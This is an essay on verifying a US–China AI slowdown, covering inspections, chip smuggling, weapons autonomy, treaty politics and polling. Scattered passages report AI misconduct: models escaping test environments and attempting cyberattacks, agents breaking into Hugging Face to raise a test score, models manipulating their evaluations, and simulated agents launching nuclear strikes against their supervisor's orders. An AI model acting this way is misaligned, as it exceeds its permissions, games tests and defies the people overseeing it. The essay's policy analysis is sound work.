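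Until better mechanisms exist, the draft relies on inspectors stationed at the data centres and requires owners to switch off any chips that nobody can check. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* expresses confidence in human inspectors, who would work alongside company staff, question them about their projects and examine the equipment. The article compares a secret training run to a plane taking off without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison is fair for a declared data centre, where inspectors know the staff and can walk around, but not for a hidden site, which would have no inspectors.

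On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, points out that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether the parties can verify it. The report deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics, which is the right way to answer a charge of naivety.

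### Smuggling, rented chips and better algorithms

Chip smuggling is the best real-world evidence of how well people can evade controls. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. In a 2025 study for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number of AI chips smuggled in 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such wide ranges are a bad sign, because a treaty would need a much more precise count.

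If Beijing gathered 100,000 of these chips and ran them for a hundred days, they could perform more than 800 times the computation that the draft allows for one run. Satellites would probably detect them if they were all in one place. A government trying to hide them would spread them over perhaps a hundred sites with 1,000 chips each, but it would then have to train one model over long-distance links that carry much less data than the cables inside a data centre. The draft bans research on this kind of training because a breakthrough would make the smuggled chips far more dangerous.

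Chip smuggling today is partly a result of weak enforcement. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes the American agency responsible for chip controls as understaffed, underfunded and poorly equipped. The Chinese government also has little reason to help Washington find smuggled chips, but if it joined a treaty it would have to find and declare them. This would help a great deal if private companies were hiding the chips, but not at all if the government itself was hiding them.

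Rented chips are easier to control, because they stay in a data centre whose owner knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long. A customer could still rent from several companies under different names and keep each job small. To prevent this, providers or inspectors would have to verify customers' identities and share information about them. If this failed, the draft agreement's members could stop renting to outsiders, as its commentary suggests.

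Better algorithms are a more serious threat. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could train it in a week on 16 H100s without anyone's permission. Progress can also come suddenly, as it did with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which cut the computing needed by as much as about two years of ordinary progress would have.

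If the research ban cut the annual improvement from 3 times to 1.5 times, the hundredfold fall would take about eleven years. The ban is therefore essential to the agreement, but it is also the hardest part for inspectors to check, because someone can have a new idea about training without buying anything or using noticeable amounts of electricity. Officials could perhaps keep in touch with the roughly 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies, of whom a few hundred may be critical, but not with the millions of people who know the basics of AI. A secret group would still need chips to test its ideas on a large scale, but a few clever people could make progress on small, legal machines.

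AI systems can also do research, and the draft would let existing ones keep running. In August 2025, existing models didn't seem capable enough to Scher and colleagues for this to matter much. A year later, Wagman notes, Amodei cited accelerating AI-assisted AI development as a reason to slow down. Besides checking whether anyone was training new models, inspectors would now need to know what people were asking existing ones to do, which is harder to check and much more intrusive.

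### What inspectors would learn

The London think tank Chatham House judges that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Coe and Vaynman's theory of inspections predicts this problem. Chatham House adds that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by treaty when it could regulate at home.

The draft partly recognises this by barring inspectors from taking data out of a training facility and by allowing more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. But the most sensitive sites are military and intelligence data centres, where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project. Lighter checks there make the agreement less useful, even though they make it easier to sign.

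Another article of the draft undoes some of the protection by requiring the coalition's technical body to pass everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments unfiltered. Scher and colleagues want this because neither government would trust an international body's conclusions. The requirement rules out Coe and Vaynman's suggestion of a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. A suspicious government would want to learn everything about its rival while revealing as little as possible about itself, and the draft can't provide both.

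Joint tests might narrow the gap. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured explosions together in the Joint Verification Experiment. The experiment helped advance arms control, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), which also warns that cooperation between rivals carries risks. American and Chinese engineers could similarly try to defeat each other's monitoring equipment in a data centre that contained nothing secret. This would require little trust, and both sides would learn how much an inspector needs to see.

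### Why autonomous weapons are harder to check

The checks described so far start from physical things such as chips and power lines, but limits on autonomous weapons concern who decides to attack. The same drone can wait for a person to approve a target or attack by itself. An inspector who took it apart might not be able to tell which it would do, and its owner could change the software the day after the inspection.

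Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast checking AI models with checking missiles under the INF Treaty. The treaty's missile sensor measured neutrons to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the outwardly identical SS-25, and experts from both sides could check its measurements against an objective standard. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models can't yet offer evidence that would convince every expert in the same way.

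Governments also disagree about what human control means. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) defines meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. Such oversight limits the independence that makes autonomous weapons attractive. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) reports wide agreement that people should stay involved in decisions to kill, and a growing view that they may exercise their judgement before they deploy the weapon. On that view, an officer could meet a requirement for human control by approving an area and a type of target, even if the weapon chose its victims on its own hours later.

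Combat makes it harder to keep people in control of weapons. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous military system may operate where it has no communications, and faster than a commander can intervene. If an enemy jams the radio link, only a drone that can attack without permission remains useful. A government could honestly promise to keep people in control and still install a mode that lets drones attack without permission when jammed, which it would then be tempted to use more widely.

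Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. Armed forces would record the operator's decision in each attack and deposit a cryptographic hash of the record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. Inspectors who later questioned an attack could ask for the record and check it against the code. This could show that a person had ordered a particular attack, but not that the weapon was unable to attack on its own. A government could also choose not to deposit codes for attacks it meant to deny.

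Even governments that want more freedom for their own weapons have a selfish reason to insist that their adversaries keep human control over theirs. If a rival's system mistakes an exercise for an attack, it may fire at them, and they can't explain the mistake to it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a computer warning of American missiles was false, and the United States benefited from his judgement as much as the Soviet Union did. By contrast, Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study of 12 language models in which simulated agents sometimes launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands.

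This argument does not depend on goodwill, and it is strongest for nuclear weapons, where each side has most to fear from the other's mistakes. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The argument is weaker for cheap drones in a battle, because one drone's mistake rarely starts a war and the side that removes the operator may win. Wanting a rival to keep human control also doesn't help a government check whether the rival has done so.

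### Wagman's pact without trust

Wagman's proposal would require less of governments than the draft agreement would. She thinks Washington and Beijing could agree on a few catastrophes to avoid, such as losing control of systems that copy themselves, design their own successors or evade oversight. They would agree in advance on warning signs, and on which steps in development to slow or pause when the signs appear. She doesn't expect them to agree on privacy, censorship, military uses of AI or a permanent limit on the speed of development.

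Her possible signs include:

- AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research on their own;
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their own evaluations;
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities;
- unusual increases in the use of computing power;
- development methods that make it harder for people to see what the systems are doing.

Existing rules suggest that governments could agree on at least some of these. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, finds that official and company frameworks in several countries share the idea of testing models for the same four dangers before release. California, China and New York all require companies to report serious incidents, and New York gives them about 72 hours to do so. However, telling a foreign rival about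 an incident is a much bigger step than telling a regulator at home.

Wagman's plan fits the first conservative assumption, that governments seek their own security and power, when the danger is losing control of a system. It fits less well when the danger is a cyber capability, because a government may want that capability for its own army. Under the pact, the government would have to slow development just as it was about to get the capability.

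The assumption that governments cheat is harder to deal with. Outsiders have some chance of noticing a large increase in computing power, but most of the other signs appear only inside the laboratory. A government that wanted to continue development could choose easy tests or report the results late. Amodei wants evaluators inside companies, and they might notice this, but Wagman recognises that they solve the problem within a company and not between rivals. She is right to try to make compliance the rational choice, but her pact depends on the same immature methods as the draft agreement, and it needs them to reveal more than whether a training run is large.

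She addresses the third assumption, that each side expects the other to cheat, by applying the same brakes to both. A suspicious government could accept this in principle, but in practice it would want to see the other side's test results before slowing down. The two sides would probably have to exchange results regularly, even in quiet periods, so that a sudden stop would be a warning.

For a world without a central authority, Wagman looks to people with experience of coordinating parties that don't trust each other. An example from her own field is the Financial Action Task Force, which can't punish a country directly. Its members assess each other's defences against money laundering and publish a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks then treat business with those countries as riskier. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that being listed reduces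 the foreign capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its national income.

The grey list imposes a real penalty without a world government, but the penalty falls mostly on smaller countries. In 2016 assessors found that the United States did badly at revealing who really owned companies, but the task force never put it on the list. A similar list for AI might discipline a country that hosted secret data centres for others, but it would be much less likely to restrain either of the two countries that matter most.

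### Goldstein and Salib's trade throttling

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib are more willing to use pressure. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. They wrote after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for a slowdown, following incidents in which unreleased models escaped from their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

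The proposal builds on the first assumption, since it relies on Beijing caring about its position and aims to make racing less attractive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing values continued racing at 5 and a deal at 3. If it is certain that Washington will carry out a threat, the deal becomes the better choice once the threatened harm exceeds 2. If Beijing thinks there is only an even chance, the harm has to exceed 4.

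Recent events give Beijing reason to doubt American threats. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let China buy more advanced chips. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) reads the decision as a sign that fear of trade disruption was reshaping American strategy, and adds that China didn't want the chips. A year later, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) still describes American policy as caught between making deals with China and firmly enforcing its chip controls, and expects a policy somewhere in between.

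China can also retaliate. It has restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, and Asia Society says this has turned export controls into a "two-way leverage contest". Critics of broad controls say the controls may also speed up China's efforts to supply itself. If they do, each use of the threat could weaken the next.

Throttling does little to address the objection that governments will cheat. It increases the penalty for cheating but doesn't help anyone detect it, so a deal would still need inspections. Trade restrictions may also take months to do damage, and a breakout could succeed before then. A government that signed under pressure would also have a strong reason to cheat if the terms kept it in second place. The threat of throttling might get China to negotiate, but the deal would have to offer it something better than staying permanently behind.

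The United States and China can each hurt the other's economy, which makes it hard to force China into a deal but could help to preserve one. Each country could punish the other's violations without a world authority. That would suit the third and fourth assumptions better than a threat that only Washington can make. It would work only while the two countries remained dependent on each other, and both are trying to become less so.

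## Domestic politics and public opinion in the countries that would sign

Throttling trade with China would also hurt American companies, which would complain to Congress. Robert Putnam, an American political scientist, described the general difficulty in "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics" (1988). A leader who negotiates with a foreign government must at the same time negotiate with people at home who can block the result. Putnam called the deals that a country's domestic players would approve its win-set. Two governments can agree only on a deal that lies in both win-sets.

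In a hypothetical negotiation, inspections are rated from 0 (none) to 10 (anywhere, at any time). An American president would accept as little as 4, but the senators whose votes he needs want at least 6. China's leader would accept up to 5, but his security services persuade him to go no higher than 4. The two leaders could have agreed on 4 or 5 by themselves, but no level satisfies both the senators and the security services.

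Putnam thought a small win-set could help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature would reject anything weaker. But if both sides have small win-sets, they may have nothing to agree on. He called it "involuntary defection" when a leader makes a promise in good faith and then can't get it approved at home. For an AI treaty signed by an American president, this may be a bigger danger than deliberate cheating.

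### Ratification and withdrawal in Washington

The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with 48 senators in favour and 51 against. It approved New START in 2010 by 71 to 26, after President Obama had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. That money was more or less a concession to the treaty's most likely opponents. A halt to frontier AI would require much more of the United States than New START did.

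Presidents can join an international agreement without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress can approve one by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 for the interim agreement on strategic weapons. A president can also make an executive agreement without asking Congress, but a 1961 law bars presidents from using one to limit American armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. Lawyers would have to argue about whether a cap on commercial training runs is such a limit.

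A US president can easily undo what a predecessor did alone. Obama joined the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, and Trump left both. Biden rejoined the Paris agreement in 2021, and Trump left it again. Treaties approved by the Senate are only a little safer. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump withdrew it from the INF Treaty, both without asking the Senate.

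The prospect of withdrawal weakens an agreement before anyone withdraws, because both governments have more reason to cheat on a deal they expect to end soon. In the repeated game described earlier, a government that puts a weight of 0.9 on the next period keeps the deal if the chance of detection is at least 11%. If each period is a year and any four-year presidential term has a one in four chance of ending the agreement, the chance that it survives a given year is 0.75^(1/4), or about 0.93. The effective weight on the next year then falls to 0.9 × 0.93 = 0.84, and the chance of detection has to be at least 1/0.84 − 1, or about 19%.

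### Companies that would lose or gain

A halt to frontier development would cost a few companies and their investors enormous sums and give everyone else a somewhat lower chance of disaster. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. AI companies fit his argument. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favour strict AI rules.

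Two earlier treaties suggest how much industry matters. When governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, American drug companies objected to routine visits. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft inspection agreement, citing trade secrets as well as national security. American chemical manufacturers campaigned for the Chemical Weapons Convention. They had helped shape its inspection rules, and they would have lost exports if the United States had stayed out, because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members. The Senate approved the convention in 1997 by 74 to 26.

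AI companies don't all want the same thing. Amodei has called for pacing, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta oppose a slowdown. A leading developer might profit from licences and tests that its smaller rivals could not afford, but it would hardly profit from a ban on its main product. Companies also don't always win. Much of the industry wanted a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop it.

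### A Chinese test for "A Narrow Path"

*A Narrow Path* (2024) is a treaty plan from ControlAI, the organisation Miotti runs. Its first phase would stop the development of superintelligence for 20 years. Each member would have a national regulator, independent of political decision-making, to license models above a certain size. It could shut down training runs, prosecute people and dissolve companies.

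A sympathetic critic has compared the plan with how Chinese officials and companies have behaved in other industries, and thinks the plan rests on four doubtful assumptions.

| Assumption about China | Evidence against it | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators can be independent | An attempt at independent regulation of the power sector failed in the early 2000s, and in 2020 regulators blocked Ant Group's share sale under pressure from above | Ask for competence, transparency and outside oversight, as in China's civil nuclear industry |
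| Local officials will enforce national rules | Officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported pollution and disabled air monitors to protect local industry | Send central inspection teams, and foreign experts who train local staff and can watch them at work |
| Companies will police themselves and stay within the limits | The retailer Pinduoduo put malware in its apps, and companies can buy chips on the grey market | Log training runs, build checks into chips, and use the Communist Party committees inside companies |
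| The government will go on wanting the treaty | States often leave treaties that no longer suit them, and China depends less and less on foreign chips | Penalise departure from the start, and offer chips, prestige and a share of the profits from safe AI |

The Ant Group case is less damaging than it looks, because a ban on superintelligence needs a government that can stop a powerful company much more than it needs an independent regulator. Chinese regulators stopped Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin and soon after the company's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised China's financial regulation. The regulators were clearly not acting independently, but Beijing had no trouble stopping a powerful company.

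The pollution case is harder to dismiss, because local officials hid the smoke even though the central government wanted cleaner air. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. A province that has backed an AI company, as Anhui has backed the speech-recognition firm iFlytek, could easily protect it in the same way. But frontier AI needs large data centres, and Beijing would have far fewer of those to inspect than it had chimneys.

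The evidence about companies is weaker. Volkswagen spent years deceiving American and European regulators with software that recognised emissions tests, so Pinduoduo's conduct doesn't set China apart. No case supports the critic's other scenario, in which a laboratory trains many small models below the legal limit and merges them into a much more capable one.

The suggested changes would help mostly if the Chinese government wanted to enforce the treaty. Party committees might stop a company from deceiving the government, but they would not keep the government itself from deceiving the United States, and giving the party more control over enforcement could make that easier. The critic considers defection by the national government the biggest problem, and adds that the United States and its leading laboratories may currently be a greater obstacle to an agreement than China is.

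China already has AI rules that a treaty could build on. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes them as the most extensive and detailed in the world, with mandatory registration and testing of models, and finds that they have not dramatically slowed innovation. The critic notes that enforcement is selective and tends to come in campaigns. Even so, Beijing would find it much easier to accept a treaty that added tests to this system than one that required a powerful new agency outside the party's control.

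### Courts, inspectors and the rule of law

Dodge and Hochberg's argument that a treaty would bind only the United States rests on a difference in what companies risk at home by breaking the rules. An American company would have to worry about prosecutors, lawsuits, journalists and its own employees, while a Chinese company that had the party's permission would have much less to fear.

One reply is that the foreign inspectors AI Frontiers proposes for laboratories and data centres could report any forbidden project they found to other governments without going through Chinese courts. They would still need Beijing to let them in, and they would learn little from interviews if engineers expected to go to prison for talking.

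American law can also hinder inspections. The Fourth Amendment protects companies from unreasonable searches, so inspectors may need a warrant when a company refuses to admit them. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether an American president would use a similar exception for the Pentagon's data centres.

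The asymmetry is mostly in how likely cheating is to be exposed. The United States would depend on inspectors and spies to catch Chinese cheating, while China could also learn of American cheating from American newspapers. This difference matters a great deal under an agreement with no inspectors, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, and matters less the more an agreement relies on inspectors. The United States therefore has good reason to want more inspection than China does, which makes it harder to find a level that both can accept. China has a different worry, which is that a newly elected American government can end an agreement that everyone has kept.

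### What Americans tell pollsters

Senators might be more willing to vote for a treaty if voters wanted one. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre, on 24–28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

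Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want a treaty, stricter national rules or just fewer changes at work. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reports that Americans want to slow development without stopping it.

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, a group that promotes AI safety policy, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online panels on 10–11 June. Asked to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Citing the 63% alone as evidence that most voters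 want to stop the development of more powerful systems would be misleading.

Treaties are popular when pollsters ask about them in general terms. *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports that 77% of 2,509 adults surveyed in February wanted the United States to help "create an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs", and 79% supported a treaty against weapons that fire without a direct human command. Republicans and Democrats were within four points of each other on both questions. But the questions didn't mention the risk of China cheating or the prospect of foreign inspectors in American data centres.

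A year earlier, the same researchers gave 1,202 adults arguments for and against a ban on lethal autonomous weapons for the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against a ban convincing, including the argument that it could give enemies an advantage. In the end, 74% still wanted a treaty with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in 2024.

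### When the question mentions China

Few pollsters have asked directly whether the United States should slow down even if China doesn't. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a poll that comes close. The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a similar Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. It is easy to agree with a "careful" approach, and neither pollster told respondents that China would end up with a superintelligence.

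In a poll from 2024 or earlier, America's New Majority Project, a Republican-leaning group, asked the same people twice about AI development. At first, 66% wanted policies that limit rapid development and 19% wanted policies that allow it. After they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, support for limits fell to 50%, and 33% wanted development to go as fast as possible. In the same poll, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. The percentages may have changed since then, but the drop suggests that a 77% majority could shrink once opponents of a treaty started to advertise.

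Many people want AI to be safe and also want their country to lead in it. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% rated it 10. Gallup finds that majorities of people who favour American advancement in AI also support regulation and multilateral cooperation.

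Americans may not agree that their country has a lead in AI to lose. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June which country was more advanced in AI, 36% said China, 12% said the United States, and a third were not sure. Voters who think China is ahead might welcome a limit on both countries, but they might also think that a freeze would keep the United States in second place.

AI researchers were less eager than the public to slow AI development when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023. Asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose a slower pace than the current one, 27% the current pace and 38% a faster one. Experts who testify before the Senate will probably disagree, which will make it easier for a senator to vote no.

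### From opinion to policy

Polls count people equally whether or not they care about the question. Someone can tell an interviewer that they want an AI treaty and never think about it again, while a company that would lose billions will keep lobbying until the vote. Many voters also have concerns about AI that a treaty on superintelligence would not address. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, would leave existing models running, so it would do little for a truck driver who expects to lose his job to one.

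Nuclear arms control is a discouraging precedent. New START, the last nuclear arms control treaty with Russia, had expired three months before YouGov's *Policy Support* (2026) surveyed 1,112 adult citizens on 15–18 May. In that survey, 58% opposed allowing the treaty to lapse without a replacement, 13% supported it and 29% were unsure. The large unsure share may partly explain why the expiry did the president so little political harm.

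Comparable Chinese evidence is scarce, but it suggests that the Chinese public is much more optimistic about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. The two publics looked more alike on autonomous weapons. In a 28-country Ipsos survey for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in the winter of 2020–21, narrow majorities in both countries opposed their use.

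Chinese respondents may also be careful about what they tell pollsters. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) measured support for the Communist Party with direct questions and with a list experiment, in which people say only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones. Support was over 90% with direct questions and between 50% and 70% with the list experiment. A question about new technology is less dangerous than one about the party, but people might be more cautious about saying that a national priority is moving too fast.

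Even an accurate poll of Chinese opinion could not predict policy. Chinese leaders sometimes respond to the public, as when they dropped most Covid restrictions within weeks of the November 2022 protests. But nobody outside the leadership knows how much the protests mattered, and people would have to be very unhappy about AI before they protested over it.

### Designs that could survive opposition at home

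If domestic interests resist agreements that would hurt them, an outright ban would face the most resistance, because AI companies would lose most from it. Polls suggest that American voters would accept strict standards much more readily than a ban.

Wagman's pact is easier to sign because companies would have to slow down only if the agreed warning signs appeared. But that may just postpone the political fight. The signs would appear just as the companies' models were becoming most valuable, so lobbyists would have strong reason to argue that they were false alarms.

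Agreements have a better chance if powerful groups gain from them. An AI agreement could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention by reserving trade in advanced chips for members, who would use them only in data centres that inspectors could visit. Nvidia would get customers and China would get chips. But many American voters would dislike this. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls to keep AI software and hardware from adversaries. American Compass' *Disfavored Nation*, based on a May 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans, reports that respondents see China as a rival or adversary.

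It also helps if existing agencies can do the work. China's nuclear regulators belong to party-led ministries but still work with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In a Program for Public Consultation survey, 80% of US adults wanted a new federal agency for AI, but Congress would have to create and fund it. Existing departments could handle shared tests and incident reports, so these would be quicker to arrange, though they also restrain rivals the least.

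A later government could still leave. Congress could make leaving harder by writing the agreement into ordinary law with a long notice period, and negotiators could spread the rewards over time, for example by releasing chips in yearly batches. A government that left would lose the next batch, although this would matter less to China each year as its own chips improved.

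## How governments and companies have acted when AI limits were proposed

Governments and companies have now responded to several real proposals to limit AI, and those responses are better evidence of how they would act than polls or models. Much of the response has been talk, such as speeches, meetings and promises to negotiate. Some has been unilateral restraint, in which a company or government holds back on its own and outsiders have to take its word for it. An agreement between governments that expect each other to cheat depends on verified restraint, which rivals, or inspectors they trust, can confirm.

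### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members have used it to ban blinding lasers and restrict incendiary bombs. In November 2013 they agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and experts first met the following May. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The principles don't prohibit any weapon. A review conference in 2021 failed to open treaty negotiations. In 2023 the members told their experts to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

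The decision of 21 November 2026 goes slightly further. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the convention's 128 members gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to write an international instrument, but put off deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them.

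The United States and Russia had different objections. American delegates preferred voluntary norms, and The Science Diplomat reported that they had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, so Washington might accept a new text if it had no legal force. Russian delegates raised procedural objections and argued that no new text was needed because the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons.

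China supports a narrower ban on autonomous weapons than its statements may suggest. In 2018 its diplomats supported banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. In a 2022 paper they described an unacceptable weapon as one that, among other things, nobody can stop once it has started and that learns on its own to do more than people expected. Few armies want such a weapon, so few would have to change their plans under this ban, which makes it shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense.

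Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Red Cross has the better case, because the experts had already spent three years on elements of an instrument. The convention works by consensus, so any member will still be able to block a binding text in 2028.

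The majority could write a treaty outside this convention, as supporters of the landmine ban did after it agreed only weaker limits on mines. They would have enough support, since 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly in December 2024 for further talks on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. But a treaty without the United States and Russia would leave out two of the armies that matter most, and Russia's neighbours have already shown with landmines that they may not stay in a ban that Russia ignores.

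A sceptic can fairly infer that the strongest military powers won't accept a legal limit on autonomous weapons while they still hope to gain from them. The talks are poor evidence about whether a limit would hold, since nobody has agreed to one and every government taking part is as free to build the weapons as it was in 2013. Advocates can point out that the United States and Russia could each have ended the talks, but neither did. Perhaps both want to avoid the publicity of a veto, and if so, campaigners have some leverage.

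### From the 2023 pause letter to pacing

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause by every important developer, and for a government moratorium if the companies would not agree. More than 30,000 people signed. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched the AI company xAI that July.

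The letter didn't explain who would verify the pause, or how. Companies ignored a request to stop, which is different from breaking a verified agreement. Amodei still thinks that a pause in 2023 "made little sense", because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

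Opinion inside the companies shifted in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause its training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. More than 1,100 employees of the leading companies, including Amodei, signed that month's petition for an international effort to pace development. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics quickly accused them of "naivety about China" and of asking Washington to stop work that they could stop themselves.

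Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. He also feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, behaving like those in the Hugging Face incident, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

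1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
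3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, expects great benefits from it, and believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

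Only the worry about authoritarian states is about rivalry. Miotti wants a ban largely because he sees no way to control a superintelligence. Amodei thinks there is a way, which is partly why he opposes a ban. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

The worry about rivals also applies to Amodei's plan for coordinating with China. A government that would secretly break an agreement to halt could also secretly break an agreement to slow down. A slowdown may also be harder to check, because inspectors would have to judge whether a permitted training run is going too fast instead of just looking for any large run. But if the other side cheats, a country that has only slowed down probably loses less than one that has stopped.

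### American and Chinese objections to pacing

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, acknowledges in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the September essay. He is more suspicious. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. A slowdown might well protect the leading company's position, but that doesn't make its safety concerns false.

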